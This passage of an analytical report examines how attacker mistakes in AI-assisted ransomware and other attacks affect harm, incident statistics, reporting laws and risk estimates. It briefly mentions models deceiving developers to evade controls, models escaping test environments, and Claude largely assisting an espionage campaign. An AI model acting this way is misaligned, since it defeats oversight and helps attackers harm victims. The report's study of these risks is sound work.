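The operator returned in July with better tools. In *JADEPUFFER evolves*, published on 20 July, Clark (2026) linked the two campaigns by their shared contact email address. This time the agent brought a purpose-built ransomware program called ENCFORGE, which targets about 180 file types, including trained AI models. Clark estimated that each model would cost $75,000 to $500,000 to rebuild.

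ENCFORGE encrypts files, although the headline *JadePuffer Returns With Ransomware Designed to Wipe AI Models* (Mascellino, 2026) suggests that it destroys them permanently. Unlike the first campaign's code, it saves the encryption key, locked so that only the holder of a second, private key can open it. The operator could therefore probably restore a victim's files if they kept the private key, though Clark did not report testing this. Clark also did not name a victim or count the encrypted files. If the Langflow server was a decoy, the second campaign may have hurt nobody.

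The new ransom note contains no Bitcoin address and tells victims to write to the email address for payment instructions. Since the operator built that address into a custom tool, it was probably genuine in the first campaign too, and a victim who wrote to it in June might have received a usable way to pay. But paying would not have recovered their data without the key.

ENCFORGE makes it less likely that destruction was the only aim, because someone who only wants to destroy files has no reason to keep a key. The operator may have noticed the mistake or read about it in Sysdig's first report. But the new tool also fits the rehearsal theory. Three days earlier, Insurance Journal had predicted that a careful builder would work on the payment side next.

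Correcting the mistake helps a victim who is willing to pay, but it also makes the crime more profitable. In the example above, a working key cuts the victim's loss from $500,000 to $100,000. If the higher profits led to more than five times as many attacks on similar victims, total losses would rise.

### Sicarii and VECT 2.0

JADEPUFFER's lost key affected one known victim. A similar defect can do more harm in *ransomware-as-a-service*, where developers supply the software and other criminals, called affiliates, carry out the attacks. The defect then affects the victims of every affiliate who uses the software.

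Sicarii, a service of this kind, began advertising for affiliates in December 2025. Computer Weekly reported that researchers at the security company Halcyon had found an error in how Sicarii handles encryption keys, which leaves both the victim and the criminal unable to recover the data. The developers may have introduced the error by relying too much on AI coding tools, but this is only a suspicion, as with the LiteLLM malware.

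Another service, VECT 2.0, has a flaw that depends on file size. According to *Severe technical flaw discovered in VECT 2.0 ransomware makes decryption impossible*, the ransomware permanently destroys files larger than 131 kilobytes while appearing to encrypt them. Many photographs are larger than that, so a company would lose most of the databases and archives it cares about. If smaller files are still recoverable, the flaw could also mislead victims who ask for proof before paying, because a criminal could restore a small file as a sample and honestly believe the rest were recoverable too.

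Warnings about such defects can keep victims from paying the ransom, but they can't restore the data. They also hurt the criminals' business, since affiliates have little reason to use ransomware if victims know that paying is not worthwhile.

### The Morris worm

Attackers made damaging mistakes long before AI coding tools existed. In November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a Cornell graduate student, released a worm (a program that copies itself from computer to computer) onto the early internet. The US appeals court that upheld his conviction in 1991 found that he had wanted to expose weak security and had designed the worm to spread widely without drawing attention.

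The worm checked whether each computer already had a copy. Morris worried that administrators would block it by having their machines falsely report one, so he programmed the worm to copy itself anyway every seventh time it got that response. He had underestimated how often the worm would check. Copies piled up until machines around the country slowed down or crashed, and dealing with them cost each site from $200 to more than $53,000. Morris and a friend sent out instructions for stopping the worm, but they arrived too late because the network was clogged.

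Runaway copying caused most of the damage from Morris's worm, because the worm was not built to steal or destroy anything. The LiteLLM malware had much the same fault 38 years later, but in that case the crash exposed a theft and probably reduced the total harm.

### Recording the two effects separately

JADEPUFFER probably failed as extortion, but the victim still lost its data, so marking the case as simply a success or a failure would leave out one of those outcomes. The AI Incident Database's *Langflow* page summarises the case as a ransom demand and an allegedly unrecoverable system, but omits the attacker's mistake that contributed to the loss.

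A better rule is to compare each attack with the same attack without the error, and to record the error's effect on the attacker's goal separately from its effect on the victim's loss. Only a reduction in the victim's loss counts as accidental safety. Each error needs its own entry because one attack can contain several.

| Error | Effect on the attacker's goal | Effect on victims' loss |
|---|---|---|
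| Amazon Q: broken code, if unintended | Blocked the deletion of files | Prevented it |
| LiteLLM: runaway copying | Cut the theft short | Probably reduced it |
| JADEPUFFER: key not kept | Left nothing to sell | Increased it if the victim would have paid for a key |
| JADEPUFFER: payment address, if invented | Sent any ransom to a stranger | No reduction |
| Sicarii: faulty key handling | Reduces income once victims know | Increases it for victims who would have paid for a key |
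| Morris worm: copying too often | Drew attention to the worm | Increased it |

The last column is also easier to fill in when the attacker's intentions are in dispute. If JADEPUFFER's operator only wanted to destroy data, discarding the key served that goal and was not a mistake. The victim's records are just as hard to recover either way.

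## How failed attacks enter or drop out of incident statistics

An analyst can record an attacker's error only if the attack becomes public, and many failed attacks never do. The public knows about the Amazon Q attack largely because the intruder talked to a news outlet, and about the LiteLLM malware because it froze the laptop of an unusually persistent engineer.

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, describe six filters between an event and a public incident database:

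- *Detection*: the harm occurs, and someone is able to notice it.
- *Attribution*: someone recognises it as an AI failure.
- *Recording*: someone makes a record, and the record survives.
- *Disclosure*: the record reaches a person who reports it.
- *Capture*: the database picks up the report.
- *Scope*: the report fits the database's definition of an incident.

An event has to pass all six filters to enter the database, so small disadvantages at each one multiply. Suppose, for illustration, that a harmful attack has an 80 per cent chance of passing each filter and a failed attack has a 50 per cent chance. About 26 per cent of the harmful attacks would reach the database, but fewer than 2 per cent of the failed ones. If the two were equally common, the database would hold about 17 harmful attacks for every failed one.

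### Where failed attacks drop out

Detection starts with harm, and a failed attack may not have caused any. The broken code in Amazon Q deleted nothing, so most users had no reason to look for it. Other mistakes make an attack easier to detect. A fault in the LiteLLM malware, for example, exposed an otherwise silent theft. The failures that analysts can study are therefore likely to be the more noticeable ones.

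Attribution is harder for a failed attack because there is less to investigate and less reason to pay for an investigation. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) tested a procedure for deciding which AI incidents need an international response. One of their ten test cases was an alleged ricin poisoning plot in India that the authorities disrupted. Nobody had confirmed that AI played a part, and the procedure discarded the case. That is reasonable for a procedure about AI, but it can exclude a serious plot simply because nobody learned enough about it.

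Records can also disappear, as part of the Amazon Q repository's history has.

The best numerical evidence is about disclosure. Each year the telecommunications company Verizon analyses security incidents that insurers, forensic firms, police forces and others share with it. It counts an incident as a breach only if someone has confirmed that data reached an unauthorised party. Across the financial sector, breaches made up 28 per cent of recorded incidents in the year to October 2024 and 34 per cent in the following year. Among financial organisations with at least 1,000 employees, Mengesha and colleagues put the shares at about 87 and 96 per cent.

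Large banks are probably not so much worse at keeping intruders away from their data. Mengesha and colleagues think it more likely that these firms handle failed attacks internally and call in outside investigators, whose records reach Verizon, mainly when there is a breach. The exact percentages don't mean much because they are based on 117 large-company breaches in one year and 50 in the next, and about 70 per cent of the sector's breaches have no company size recorded. But the gap is so wide that under-reporting of failed attacks probably explains much of it.

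Whether a failed attack gets recorded depends heavily on news coverage. The AI Incident Database relies on people who send in reports, mostly press articles. It has received 5,866 submissions, and 123 named contributors made 4,932 of them. Most contributors send in stories they happen to read rather than searching systematically. A failed attack is less newsworthy unless it involves a famous company or a frightening message, and the Amazon Q attack involved both. Mengesha and colleagues add that governments sometimes suppress terrorism cases for national security reasons, which would affect biological plots in particular.

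Near misses can drop out even after a database has accepted them. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) merged the AI Incident Database, the OECD's monitor and AIAAIC into a set of 9,001 incidents up to September 2026, after screening the OECD's reports for whether harm had occurred. That suited their research on harm, but anyone who reuses the merged data will find few of the OECD's near misses in it.

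Nobody has measured how many failed attacks each filter removes. Detection and disclosure probably remove the most, because a failed attack often leaves no visible damage and the people who notice it can usually keep it to themselves. Capture and scope affect only cases that are already public.

### The Agent Incident Registry

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 487 events involving AI agents and similar systems that became public between 2022 and early September 2026. It records separately whether each event involved realized harm and how it came to light.

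| How the event came to light | Records | With realized harm | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempt seen in the wild | 110 | 92 | 18 |
| Safety failure with no attacker | 92 | 87 | 5 |
| Responsible disclosure of a weakness | 199 | 2 | 197 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 | 83 |

The registry has 303 records without realized harm, of which 280 are weaknesses that someone reported responsibly or attacks that researchers staged. The other 23 are among the registry's 202 real attacks and safety failures. Five of the 23 had no attacker, which leaves at most 18 failed attacks in almost five years.

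Kumar and colleagues warn against concluding from the table that 84 per cent of real attacks do harm. The registry depends on what people choose to publish, and they write that "controls that hold are seldom reported". Their counts therefore don't estimate how often agents fail, how risky a company's products are or how well a safeguard works.

A single publisher can change the share of recorded incidents that involve realized harm. One independent research site supplied 75 of the 336 records in which a generative AI agent acted, and none of those 75 involved realized harm. Excluding that site raises the share of these records with realized harm from 24 to 31 per cent.

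Some of the 92 harmful attacks may also have been near misses that could have done far more harm, but the yes-or-no label doesn't record this.

The registry is even less informative about what stopped an attack, because the sources for 390 of its 487 records do not mention how any safeguard performed. Kumar and colleagues record which guardrails were in place, whether the agent or attacker got past them and what the company fixed afterwards, but they describe no field for an attacker's mistake. Even with better sources, the registry would therefore not record when such a mistake stopped an attack. They also disclose that their employer sells security products for AI agents, which could have influenced which events they looked for.

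Aviation has collected reports of near misses for much longer. NASA runs the voluntary Aviation Safety Reporting System, which merges several reports of one event into a single record. NASA warns that the reports cannot show how many events occur in total or establish a stable trend. They are useful for learning how things go wrong. People in aviation have good reason to file them because a prompt report usually protects them from discipline.

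In aviation, the person who made the mistake can file the report. That arrangement doesn't transfer easily to attacks, because the attacker is a criminal who will not report anything. The account has to come from the target or from the company whose model the attacker used, and it may be that neither knows why the attack failed.

### What a rising total means

In mid-2026 the AI Incident Database held 1,460 incidents, and the OECD's monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, according to Mengesha and colleagues. MIT's AI Incident Tracker reclassifies the AI Incident Database's records by cause and type of harm, so its total is not independent evidence.

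The OECD's monitor is larger partly because of how its software turns news articles into events. The software gathers clusters of articles and sorts them into incidents, hazards and unrelated material. It processes articles in four-day windows, so a story that returns to the news months later can become a second event. A near miss may therefore appear several times if it gets a lot of press, or not at all if nobody publicises it.

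One entry can also stand for many harms. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for cases in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and found 12 entries for 2025. Those entries represented between 10,014 and 110,025 harms, because a few of them summarised a pattern of behaviour.

Even a perfectly consistent database would be hard to interpret, because a raw count depends on how readily people report incidents, how much people use AI, and how often each use does harm. Self-driving cars illustrate this well because US regulators require crash reports and the industry publishes mileage. Reported incidents rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025, but Mengesha and colleagues estimate that the distance driven rose from about 57 million miles to 187 million. The rate therefore fell from about 9.4 to 5.4 incidents per million miles.

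For attacks, the equivalent of mileage is the number of attempts, which nobody knows. The count in a database is roughly:

recorded harmful attacks = attempts × share that do harm × share of those that reach the database

Suppose attackers make 100 attempts in one year and 20 per cent do harm. The next year they make 400 attempts and 5 per cent do harm. Both years produce 20 harmful attacks, so if reporting stays the same, a database that records only harmful attacks shows no change even though the number of attempts has quadrupled.

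The fall from 20 to 5 per cent could have happened because defences improved or because AI tools attracted less skilled attackers who make more mistakes, and the count would be the same either way.

Mengesha and colleagues looked for a trend in AI-enabled attacks on large financial organisations and concluded that the evidence did not support one. The AI Incident Database had one matching entry for the first year and two for the second. To calculate a rate, they would also have needed the number of attacks that failed or that nobody noticed. They reached no classification for deepfake investment scams either, and mention research suggesting that only about 4.8 per cent of victims of mass-market fraud complain to a public body or a Better Business Bureau. Most of that harm never reaches the official figures, even though the victims have lost money, and the target of a failed attack has less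 reason to complain than they do.

### Which near misses companies must report

Governments could fill the gap by requiring companies to report near misses, but most current reporting requirements are triggered by harm. The table compares two state laws, the code of practice that accompanies the European Union's AI Act, and a bill in the US Congress.

| Rule | Triggers that need no injury or damage | Triggers that need harm | Usual deadline |
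|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | A model deceives its developer to evade controls | Unauthorised access to model weights, or loss of control, that causes death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk | 15 days |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Same as California | Same as California | 72 hours |
| EU code of practice | A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | Death; serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 to 15 days |
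| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Unauthorised access to model weights; loss of control; a model deceives its developer | The remaining trigger | 72 hours |

California's SB 53 applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The enacted text, which the legislation archive AGORA reproduces as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines four kinds of "critical safety incident". Model weights are the numbers that determine how a model turns inputs into outputs, and anyone with a copy can run the model. Developers must report the theft of a model's weights only if the theft results in death or bodily injury. Gomez and colleagues quote wording that also includes property damage, which the reporting provision doesn't mention.

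California defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The deception trigger is the only one that doesn't require harm, but the deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it and must show that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

Legislators narrowed the bill by limiting certain categories of incident "to those that actually result in harm". The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 11 September 2025, lists this change among the amendments that had answered opponents' concerns. The bill became law on 29 September.

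The change later affected New York too. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), the state's governor reportedly threatened to veto the RAISE Act or replace all of it with California's law. The compromise replaced much of the original text with California's wording. The amending bill published by the New York State Senate has the same four triggers, but New York set a shorter deadline, which starts once a developer has good reason to believe an incident has occurred. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026).

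The EU AI Act defines a serious incident by its results. Gomez and colleagues found that all four of the Act's categories require harm to have occurred, with a partial exception for breaches of fundamental rights. The code of practice, which sets out how developers of general-purpose models can comply, is somewhat broader, since it includes serious cybersecurity breaches. It also requires reports to describe the chain of events and analyze the root cause. Of the rules in the table, the code is the most likely to produce an explanation of why an attack failed. But the reports go to the European AI Office, which has no duty to publish them.

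The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, would cover more near misses than any of these because three of its four triggers require no harm. It would also override the reporting rules in state laws such as SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

Even so, the state laws and the federal bill would miss most of the attacks this report covers. Apart from catastrophes, their reporting triggers concern a developer losing control of its own model or its weights. The attackers in the September 2025 espionage campaign used Claude through accounts, as other customers do, and didn't need its weights. Claude largely did what they asked, and no known damage came close to $1 billion. SB 53 was not yet in force, but even if it had been, it probably wouldn't have required a report. The FRONTIER Act's wider triggers don't clearly cover the campaign either. The Amazon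 Q intruder altered the code of an extension rather than a model.

The public will learn little from the reports that companies do file. On California's form, companies give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of a model, but there is no specific question about what limited the harm. California and New York both exempt individual reports from public-records requests. California will publish anonymised, aggregated information each year from 2027, and New York from 2028, so outsiders may get another total that they cannot break down by cause.

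### Why companies keep near misses quiet

Gomez and colleagues point out that AI developers are usually the only ones who can see a dangerous event before it does harm, and that they have the least incentive to report it. A company that publishes a near miss risks bad press, lawsuits and lost customers, and may help the next attacker if the weakness hasn't been fixed. Most of the benefit of publishing goes to others, who can check their own systems for the same weakness.

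Companies disclose little even when harm has occurred. Allmendinger and colleagues matched 1,901 incidents to companies' filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, where they must disclose material risks to investors. The companies involved had reported fewer than 2 per cent of the incidents in these filings. For half the incidents, they had not disclosed even the general type of risk, either before the incident or in the next regular filing. These figures exclude blog posts and security bulletins, where companies may say more. A risk is material only if a reasonable investor would consider it important, and an attack that cost the company nothing will seldom meet that test.

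AI companies voluntarily publish some failed attacks in reports on how criminals and spies misuse their models. Verizon's 2026 analysis, for example, draws on Anthropic's data about 793 confirmed "threat actors" who broke the AI company's rules between March 2025 and February 2026. The median actor sought help with about 15 attack techniques. The sample is useful but includes only people Anthropic caught.

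Careless attackers are presumably easier to catch, so the attackers a developer detects may make attackers in general look less competent than they are. Anthropic might never have counted the 2025 espionage campaign if it had been shorter. Developers also cannot monitor people who run a downloadable model on their own computers, so their reports omit them.

Voluntary reports also favour near misses in which the company stopped the attack. A company can take credit for that, as Google did with the AI-built exploit, but if it escaped only because the attacker made a mistake, it has to admit that its defences failed. Amazon disclosed the syntax error only after the intruder had gone to the press. The record of these accidental escapes is therefore probably the least complete.

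### Whether regulators could cope

One objection to a broader reporting duty is that regulators would receive more reports than they could read. If each of the 793 actors in Anthropic's data had made a single reportable attempt, Anthropic alone would have filed about 15 reports a week. Officials busy with harmless cases may overlook a serious one. The FRONTIER Act might cause this problem even with its short list of triggers, since "loss of control" could include every model that gets out of a test environment. As introduced, the bill provides no money for the office that would receive the reports.

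Other fields have found ways to limit the number of reports. Gomez and colleagues cite the World Health Organization's rules, which require countries to report even a single case of a few diseases, such as smallpox. They also cite the EU's rules for financial firms, which set numerical thresholds and require firms to group incidents with the same root cause. Grouping failed attacks this way would turn a thousand attempts through one opening into a single report that states the number of attempts.

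*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a plan for insuring AI agents, proposes that companies be required to disclose severe incidents and allowed to report others anonymously to a voluntary database modelled on NASA's for aviation. Anonymity would make reporting less embarrassing, and a voluntary scheme is unlikely to overwhelm anyone with reports. But companies would still choose what to report, so the database would be no better at showing how often attacks fail than NASA's is at showing how often aviation incidents occur.

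This is a strong objection to a separate report for every attempt, but a much weaker one to a regular tally. A developer could state how many attempts it found, how far they got, and whether a defence, a mistake or something else ended them. SB 53 already requires large developers to send the state a summary of certain risk assessments, normally every three months, so a tally would not need an entirely new channel. The tally would still omit any attempts the developer failed to detect, and having to count near misses would give developers some reason to search for them less thoroughly.

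## How to count near misses in a risk estimate

A tally of failed attempts can help a forecaster only if each attempt has a sensible weight. Counting a near miss as a disaster exaggerates the risk, while ignoring it gives it a weight of zero. Nuclear engineers and insurers usually choose a weight between these extremes by estimating the conditional probability of harm.

### The nuclear precursor programme

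The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has done this since 1979, when it set up its Accident Sequence Precursor Program shortly after the accident at Three Mile Island. *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment* (Sattison, 2004) reports that a year earlier, a committee that reviewed the first major study of reactor risk had recommended making more use of plants' operating records. Damage to a reactor's core is very rare, but equipment failures that could lead to it are common enough to study. The NRC calls the more serious of these events precursors.

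NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) sets out the procedure:

1. Power companies report certain failures to the NRC, as the law requires.
2. A contractor compares each report with a list of warning signs, such as a loss of outside power or the failure of a safety system. About 85 per cent of reports go no further.
3. An analyst reviews the rest and drops any that a simple calculation shows to be minor.
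4. The analyst enters the remaining failures into a computer model of the plant and calculates the chance of core damage, unless an inspection has already produced a suitable estimate.

If something disturbed the plant, such as a loss of outside power, the analyst calculates the *conditional core damage probability*, the chance that the event would have ended in core damage. If a safety device was out of order but nothing else happened, the analyst calculates how much the chance of core damage rose while it was unavailable. An event generally counts as a precursor if the result is at least one in a million. The NRC calls a precursor important at one in 10,000 and significant at one in 1,000.

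As a simplified example, suppose a reactor loses outside power and has two backup generators, each of which fails to start once in 100 attempts. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing both is one in 10,000. If one generator was already broken, the chance is one in 100, and the analyst uses that figure even if the other generator started, because the purpose is to estimate how close the plant came to losing all its power.

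Power companies filed 165 reports in 2024, according to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025). Only 24 passed the first screening, and nine of those turned out to be precursors. A tenth precursor came from an inspection. The precursors did not include an event at the Watts Bar plant, where an operator mistakenly closed a valve while the parallel cooling system was down for maintenance, leaving neither system able to do its job. The operator reopened the valve four minutes later, and inspectors rated the event's safety significance as very low.

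The weights given to near misses matter much more than their number. The NRC identified 74 precursors between 2015 and 2024, and two of them, both losses of outside power, account for about 65 per cent of the total risk. On average, those two each carried about 67 times as much risk as the other 72. Counting all 74 equally would have given the two less than 3 per cent of the weight.

The programme also estimated the frequency of severe accidents. For its first report, analysts reviewed about 19,400 reports from 1969 to 1979 and found 169 precursors. Sattison gives the resulting estimate as 2.3 × 10⁻³ cases of severe core damage per reactor-year, or about one every 435 reactor-years. The estimate for 1980 and 1981 was 1.6 × 10⁻⁴, or about one every 6,250 reactor-years. Sattison attributes the fall to more reliable systems and extra protective features, but warns against reading long-term trends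 from the programme's reports because its methods changed often. Modarres, Martz and Kaminskiy (1996), in *The Accident Sequence Precursor Analysis*, likewise judged the programme useful but called for more care in interpreting its results.

AI companies could adopt the idea more easily than they could estimate the numbers. The NRC has mandatory reporting, inspectors stationed at every plant and decades of data on how often pumps and generators fail. Nothing comparable exists for attacks that involve AI, and many failed ones never become public. Even the NRC doesn't use the programme for attacks, because it excludes security-related reports. Unlike faulty equipment, attackers look for the weakest point and may return after a failure with a better plan.

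### Woo's downward counterfactuals

Gordon Woo, who models catastrophes at the risk company RMS, starts from a past event and looks for ways it could have been worse. Psychologists call such an alternative a downward counterfactual, and have found that people more often imagine how things could have gone better.

In *Downward Counterfactual Search for Extreme Events*, Woo describes a search in which an analyst takes a notable event and looks for a plausible change that would have increased the loss by perhaps 10 per cent. The analyst then looks for larger increases until no plausible ones are left. Woo suggests doing this around a table, with each person adding a change in turn.

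One of Woo's examples starts with the EgyptAir crash of October 1999, in which a pilot deliberately brought down an airliner that had just left New York. Woo imagines the aircraft instead hitting people near the coast, then a district of the city, and finally a skyscraper. The last version resembles the attacks of September 2001, and Osama bin Laden reportedly had a similar idea when he heard about the crash.

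This search produces scenarios but doesn't show how likely they are. To estimate that, Woo's *Counterfactual Disaster Risk Analysis* multiplies the frequency of near misses by the chance that each one turns into a disaster. When the Soufrière Hills volcano on Montserrat began erupting in 1995, it had been quiet since 1630, and counting eruptions alone would have suggested a yearly chance of about 0.3 per cent. But the volcano had gone through three periods of unrest in about a century. Including these, Woo puts the yearly chance at about 1 per cent, which implies that each period had roughly a one-in-three chance of leading to an eruption.

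Lloyd's *Reimagining history* (2017), which Woo wrote with two colleagues for the London insurance market, extends this to several kinds of near miss:

yearly frequency of severe loss = sum, over each kind of near miss, of (its yearly frequency × the chance that it leads to severe loss)

The report lists terrorist plots and computer hacking among the events that analysts could treat this way. A plot's chance of success depends on how often security services stop plots and how often plots fail for technical reasons, which correspond closely to defence and attacker error. Woo estimates that the 2006 plot to bomb transatlantic airliners, which the authorities broke up, had about an 8 per cent chance of success. The estimate takes both rates into account and depends on the number of plotters, because each extra person gives the security services another way to find the group. Woo doesn't give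 the technical failure rate separately, though it would be more useful for measuring accidental safety.

Some cases can't be assigned to just one of the two rates. When terrorists attacked the In Amenas gas plant in Algeria in 2013, one of their own stray bullets caused a power cut, and the plant automatically shut down. Woo credits this with preventing a massive gas explosion. The plant would have kept running if the bullet hadn't cut the power, and the power cut alone might not have helped, so an analyst should record both the attackers' error and the defence.

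Two separate things limited the WannaCry ransomware attack of May 2017. Microsoft had released a fix for the underlying flaw 59 days earlier, so only a small proportion of computers were vulnerable. The ransomware also contained a kill switch, which someone found by accident. Lloyd's notes that the losses would have been much greater if the attack had come before the fix, and that the ransomware would have spread further if nobody had found the switch. Lloyd's doesn't estimate the size or probability of either outcome.

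### What past cyberattacks could have cost

Gallagher Re, a reinsurance broker, and CyberCube, a company that models cyber risk, estimated such losses for two other attacks. Gallagher Re's *A History of Near Misses* follows six steps. The analysts choose an event, identify the features that affected the loss, decide how far each could plausibly have differed, make the changes, model the new loss and write up the scenario.

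In July 2021 criminals spread ransomware through Kaseya software that IT contractors use to manage their customers' computers. The ransomware reached about 1,500 organisations. In December 2022 another ransomware attack disrupted the email service that the hosting company Rackspace ran for about 30,000 customers. Each row below includes the changes from earlier rows for the same attack.

| Attack | Version | Companies filing insurance claims | Median insured loss |
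|---|---|---|---|
| Kaseya | As it happened | 70 | $58 million |
| | It also spreads through Kaseya's cloud services | 399 | $451 million |
| | A slow response lets it run on more systems | 845 | $968 million |
| | It destroys data instead of locking it | 1,786 | $3,100 million |
| Rackspace | As it happened | 14 | $9 million |
| | Customers have no other email service to move to | 63 | $56 million |
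| | The attackers use a flaw that nobody has fixed | 179 | $168 million |
| | The attack spreads to other Rackspace services | 1,434 | $2,148 million |

The model's median loss rises about 53-fold for Kaseya and 239-fold for Rackspace. The losses for the attacks as they happened are also model estimates. For the real Kaseya attack, the middle 90 per cent of modelled losses runs from $12 million to $230 million.

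The losses grow so fast because the model multiplies a series of rates. For the real Kaseya attack, it starts with 100,000 infected companies and multiplies by 10 and 15 per cent to get the 1,500 organisations. Further rates for failed controls, serious disruption and insurance claims bring the number down to about 70. The first change doubles both the number of infected companies and the 10 per cent rate, which quadruples the attack's reach before any of the later rates change.

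Gallagher Re gives no probability for any of these changes, so forecasters can't use the figures directly. If the worst version of Kaseya had a 1 per cent chance, a loss of $3,100 million would add about $31 million to the expected cost. If it had a 10 per cent chance, it would add $310 million, more than five times the median for the real attack. An insurer can use the scenario to check whether it could survive such a loss, but needs a probability to set a price.

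None of the six changes involves correcting an attacker's mistake. The final Kaseya change could result from a mistake, since JADEPUFFER's agent made its victim's files unrecoverable by failing to keep the key. An analyst looking for worse versions of an attack should therefore consider adding mistakes as well as correcting them.

*Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) combines the probability and size of losses from accidents by multiplying the chance of a failure, the chance that it leads to harm, and the average severity of that harm. For attacks, the number of attempts would replace the chance of a failure. The NRC and Woo's plot estimates mainly supply the chance that an attempt leads to harm, and Gallagher Re helps with the average severity.

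### Twenty attempts

The timing of the attacker's mistakes also matters. In an invented example, criminals make 20 attempts against a company. Defences stop 12, attacker error stops seven, and one does harm, so the harm rate is 5 per cent. Better AI tools then halve the attackers' error rate.

The answer depends on whether the attackers run into the defences before or after they make their mistakes.

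| | Defences first, errors later | Errors first, defences later |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 20 | 20 |
| Stopped at the first stage | 12 by defences (60%) | 7 by errors (35%) |
| Reach the second stage | 8 | 13 |
| Stopped at the second stage | 7 by errors (87.5%) | 12 by defences (92.3%) |
| Do harm | 1 (5%) | 1 (5%) |

If the errors come after the defences, eight attempts still get past the defences. The error rate among them falls from 87.5 to 43.75 per cent, so 56.25 per cent now succeed:

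20 × 0.40 × 0.5625 = 4.5 harmful attacks, or 22.5 per cent

If the errors come first, the error rate falls from 35 to 17.5 per cent. That leaves 16.5 attempts to face the defences, which still let through one in 13:

20 × 0.825 × 1/13 ≈ 1.27 harmful attacks, or about 6.3 per cent

The same improvement in the attackers' tools makes harm 4.5 times as common when the errors come late, but only about 1.3 times as common when they come early. If the errors disappeared completely, the harm rates would be 40 and 7.7 per cent respectively. The results differ because late errors are the last thing protecting the company, while most attackers who avoid early errors still face a strong defence.

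Real attackers make mistakes both before and after they meet the defences. If three of the seven errors came before and four came after, halving both error rates would raise the harm rate to about 16.3 per cent. Attacks with many steps need a longer calculation, but the order of errors and defences still matters.

All these figures assume that the defences work equally well against more capable attackers. That may be too optimistic, because a tool that helps someone write working code may also help them avoid detection. If the defences in the second case stop only 80 per cent of the attempts that reach them, instead of 92.3 per cent, the harm rate rises from 6.3 to 16.5 per cent (20 × 0.825 × 0.20 = 3.3 attacks). In the first case, if the defences stop 50 per cent instead of 60, the rate rises from 22.5 to about 28 per cent.

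The assumption could also be too pessimistic. Attackers whose code works only because a model corrected it may still be careless about hiding their tracks, so the defences may stop them more often than they stopped experienced attackers. An analyst should estimate how well the defences work against each group separately, if the records allow it.

An incident record needs to include the stage at which the attempt failed. If it lists only "attacker error", the analyst can't tell whether halving the error rate would lead to a harm rate of 6.3 per cent, 22.5 per cent or something in between. The syntax error in the Amazon Q attack, if it was a mistake, came after the defences that should have stopped the release.

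An attempt that fails early leaves the later defences untested. When the errors come first, only 13 of the 20 attempts reach the company's defences. An analyst who divides the 12 that the defences stopped by all 20 attempts will conclude that they work 60 per cent of the time, when they stopped 92.3 per cent of what reached them. Crediting the defences with all 19 failures would instead overstate how well they work. The company can learn more by running a harmless imitation of the attack against the later defences, as long as it resembles what a competent attacker would do.

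Twenty attempts are also too few for a precise estimate. With one harmful attack in 20, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.1 to 25 per cent, even if the attempts are independent. Records can mislead even when they are much longer than a company's single year of mild attacks. Lloyd's repeatedly simulated 110 years of hurricanes from the same model and found that the average yearly loss varied from 69 to 142 per cent of the true value, again with 95 per cent confidence.

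### How people judge near misses

Near misses often reassure people more than they should. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman has described how people judge decisions by their results, a habit called outcome bias. Lloyd's sees the same habit in insurance, where a large unexpected loss leads to an investigation but a profitable year seldom does.

Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley tested this by asking business students, NASA staff and contractors to evaluate a manager in a story who had skipped checks on an unmanned spacecraft to save time. Each participant read one of three endings. In one, the mission went smoothly. In another, a design flaw caused trouble, but the spacecraft survived because the sun happened to be in a favourable position. In the third, the sun's position was unfavourable and the spacecraft was lost. The manager made the same decisions in all three versions. Participants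 rated the manager whose spacecraft survived by luck about as highly as the one whose mission went smoothly (Tinsley, Dillon and Madsen, *How to Avoid Catastrophe*, 2011).

How people interpret a near miss can change how much risk they take afterwards. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) used scenarios about hurricane evacuation, Caribbean cruises and deep-water oil drilling. People who thought of a near miss as a disaster that did not happen underestimated the danger and took more risks, while those who thought of it as a disaster that *almost* happened were more willing to take precautions.

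"It was prevented" and "it almost happened" both leave out what stopped the disaster. "It was prevented" also suggests that someone or something was protecting the victims. That fairly describes Google's action against the AI-built exploit but is misleading for Amazon Q, where the company's checks had failed. "It almost happened" is more accurate for Amazon Q, though it could cause too much alarm if the AI model would have refused the instruction anyway.

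These experiments show how people react to a near miss, not how much weight it deserves. Someone who becomes more cautious after reading that a disaster almost happened hasn't necessarily estimated the risk correctly. Readers can judge the risk better from a record that describes each barrier and where the attempt stopped than from either phrase.

### Objections to counting near misses

Critics can fairly object that counterfactuals are subjective, because two analysts may imagine different worse outcomes for the same attack and give them very different probabilities. This is less of a problem for some natural hazards. A huge solar storm missed the Earth in July 2012, and Lloyd's puts the chance of a hit that month at about 4 per cent, because the sun rotates about once every 25 days and the storm's source would have faced the Earth for about one of them. In 2004, forecasters at one point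 gave Hurricane Ivan a 25 per cent chance of striking New Orleans.

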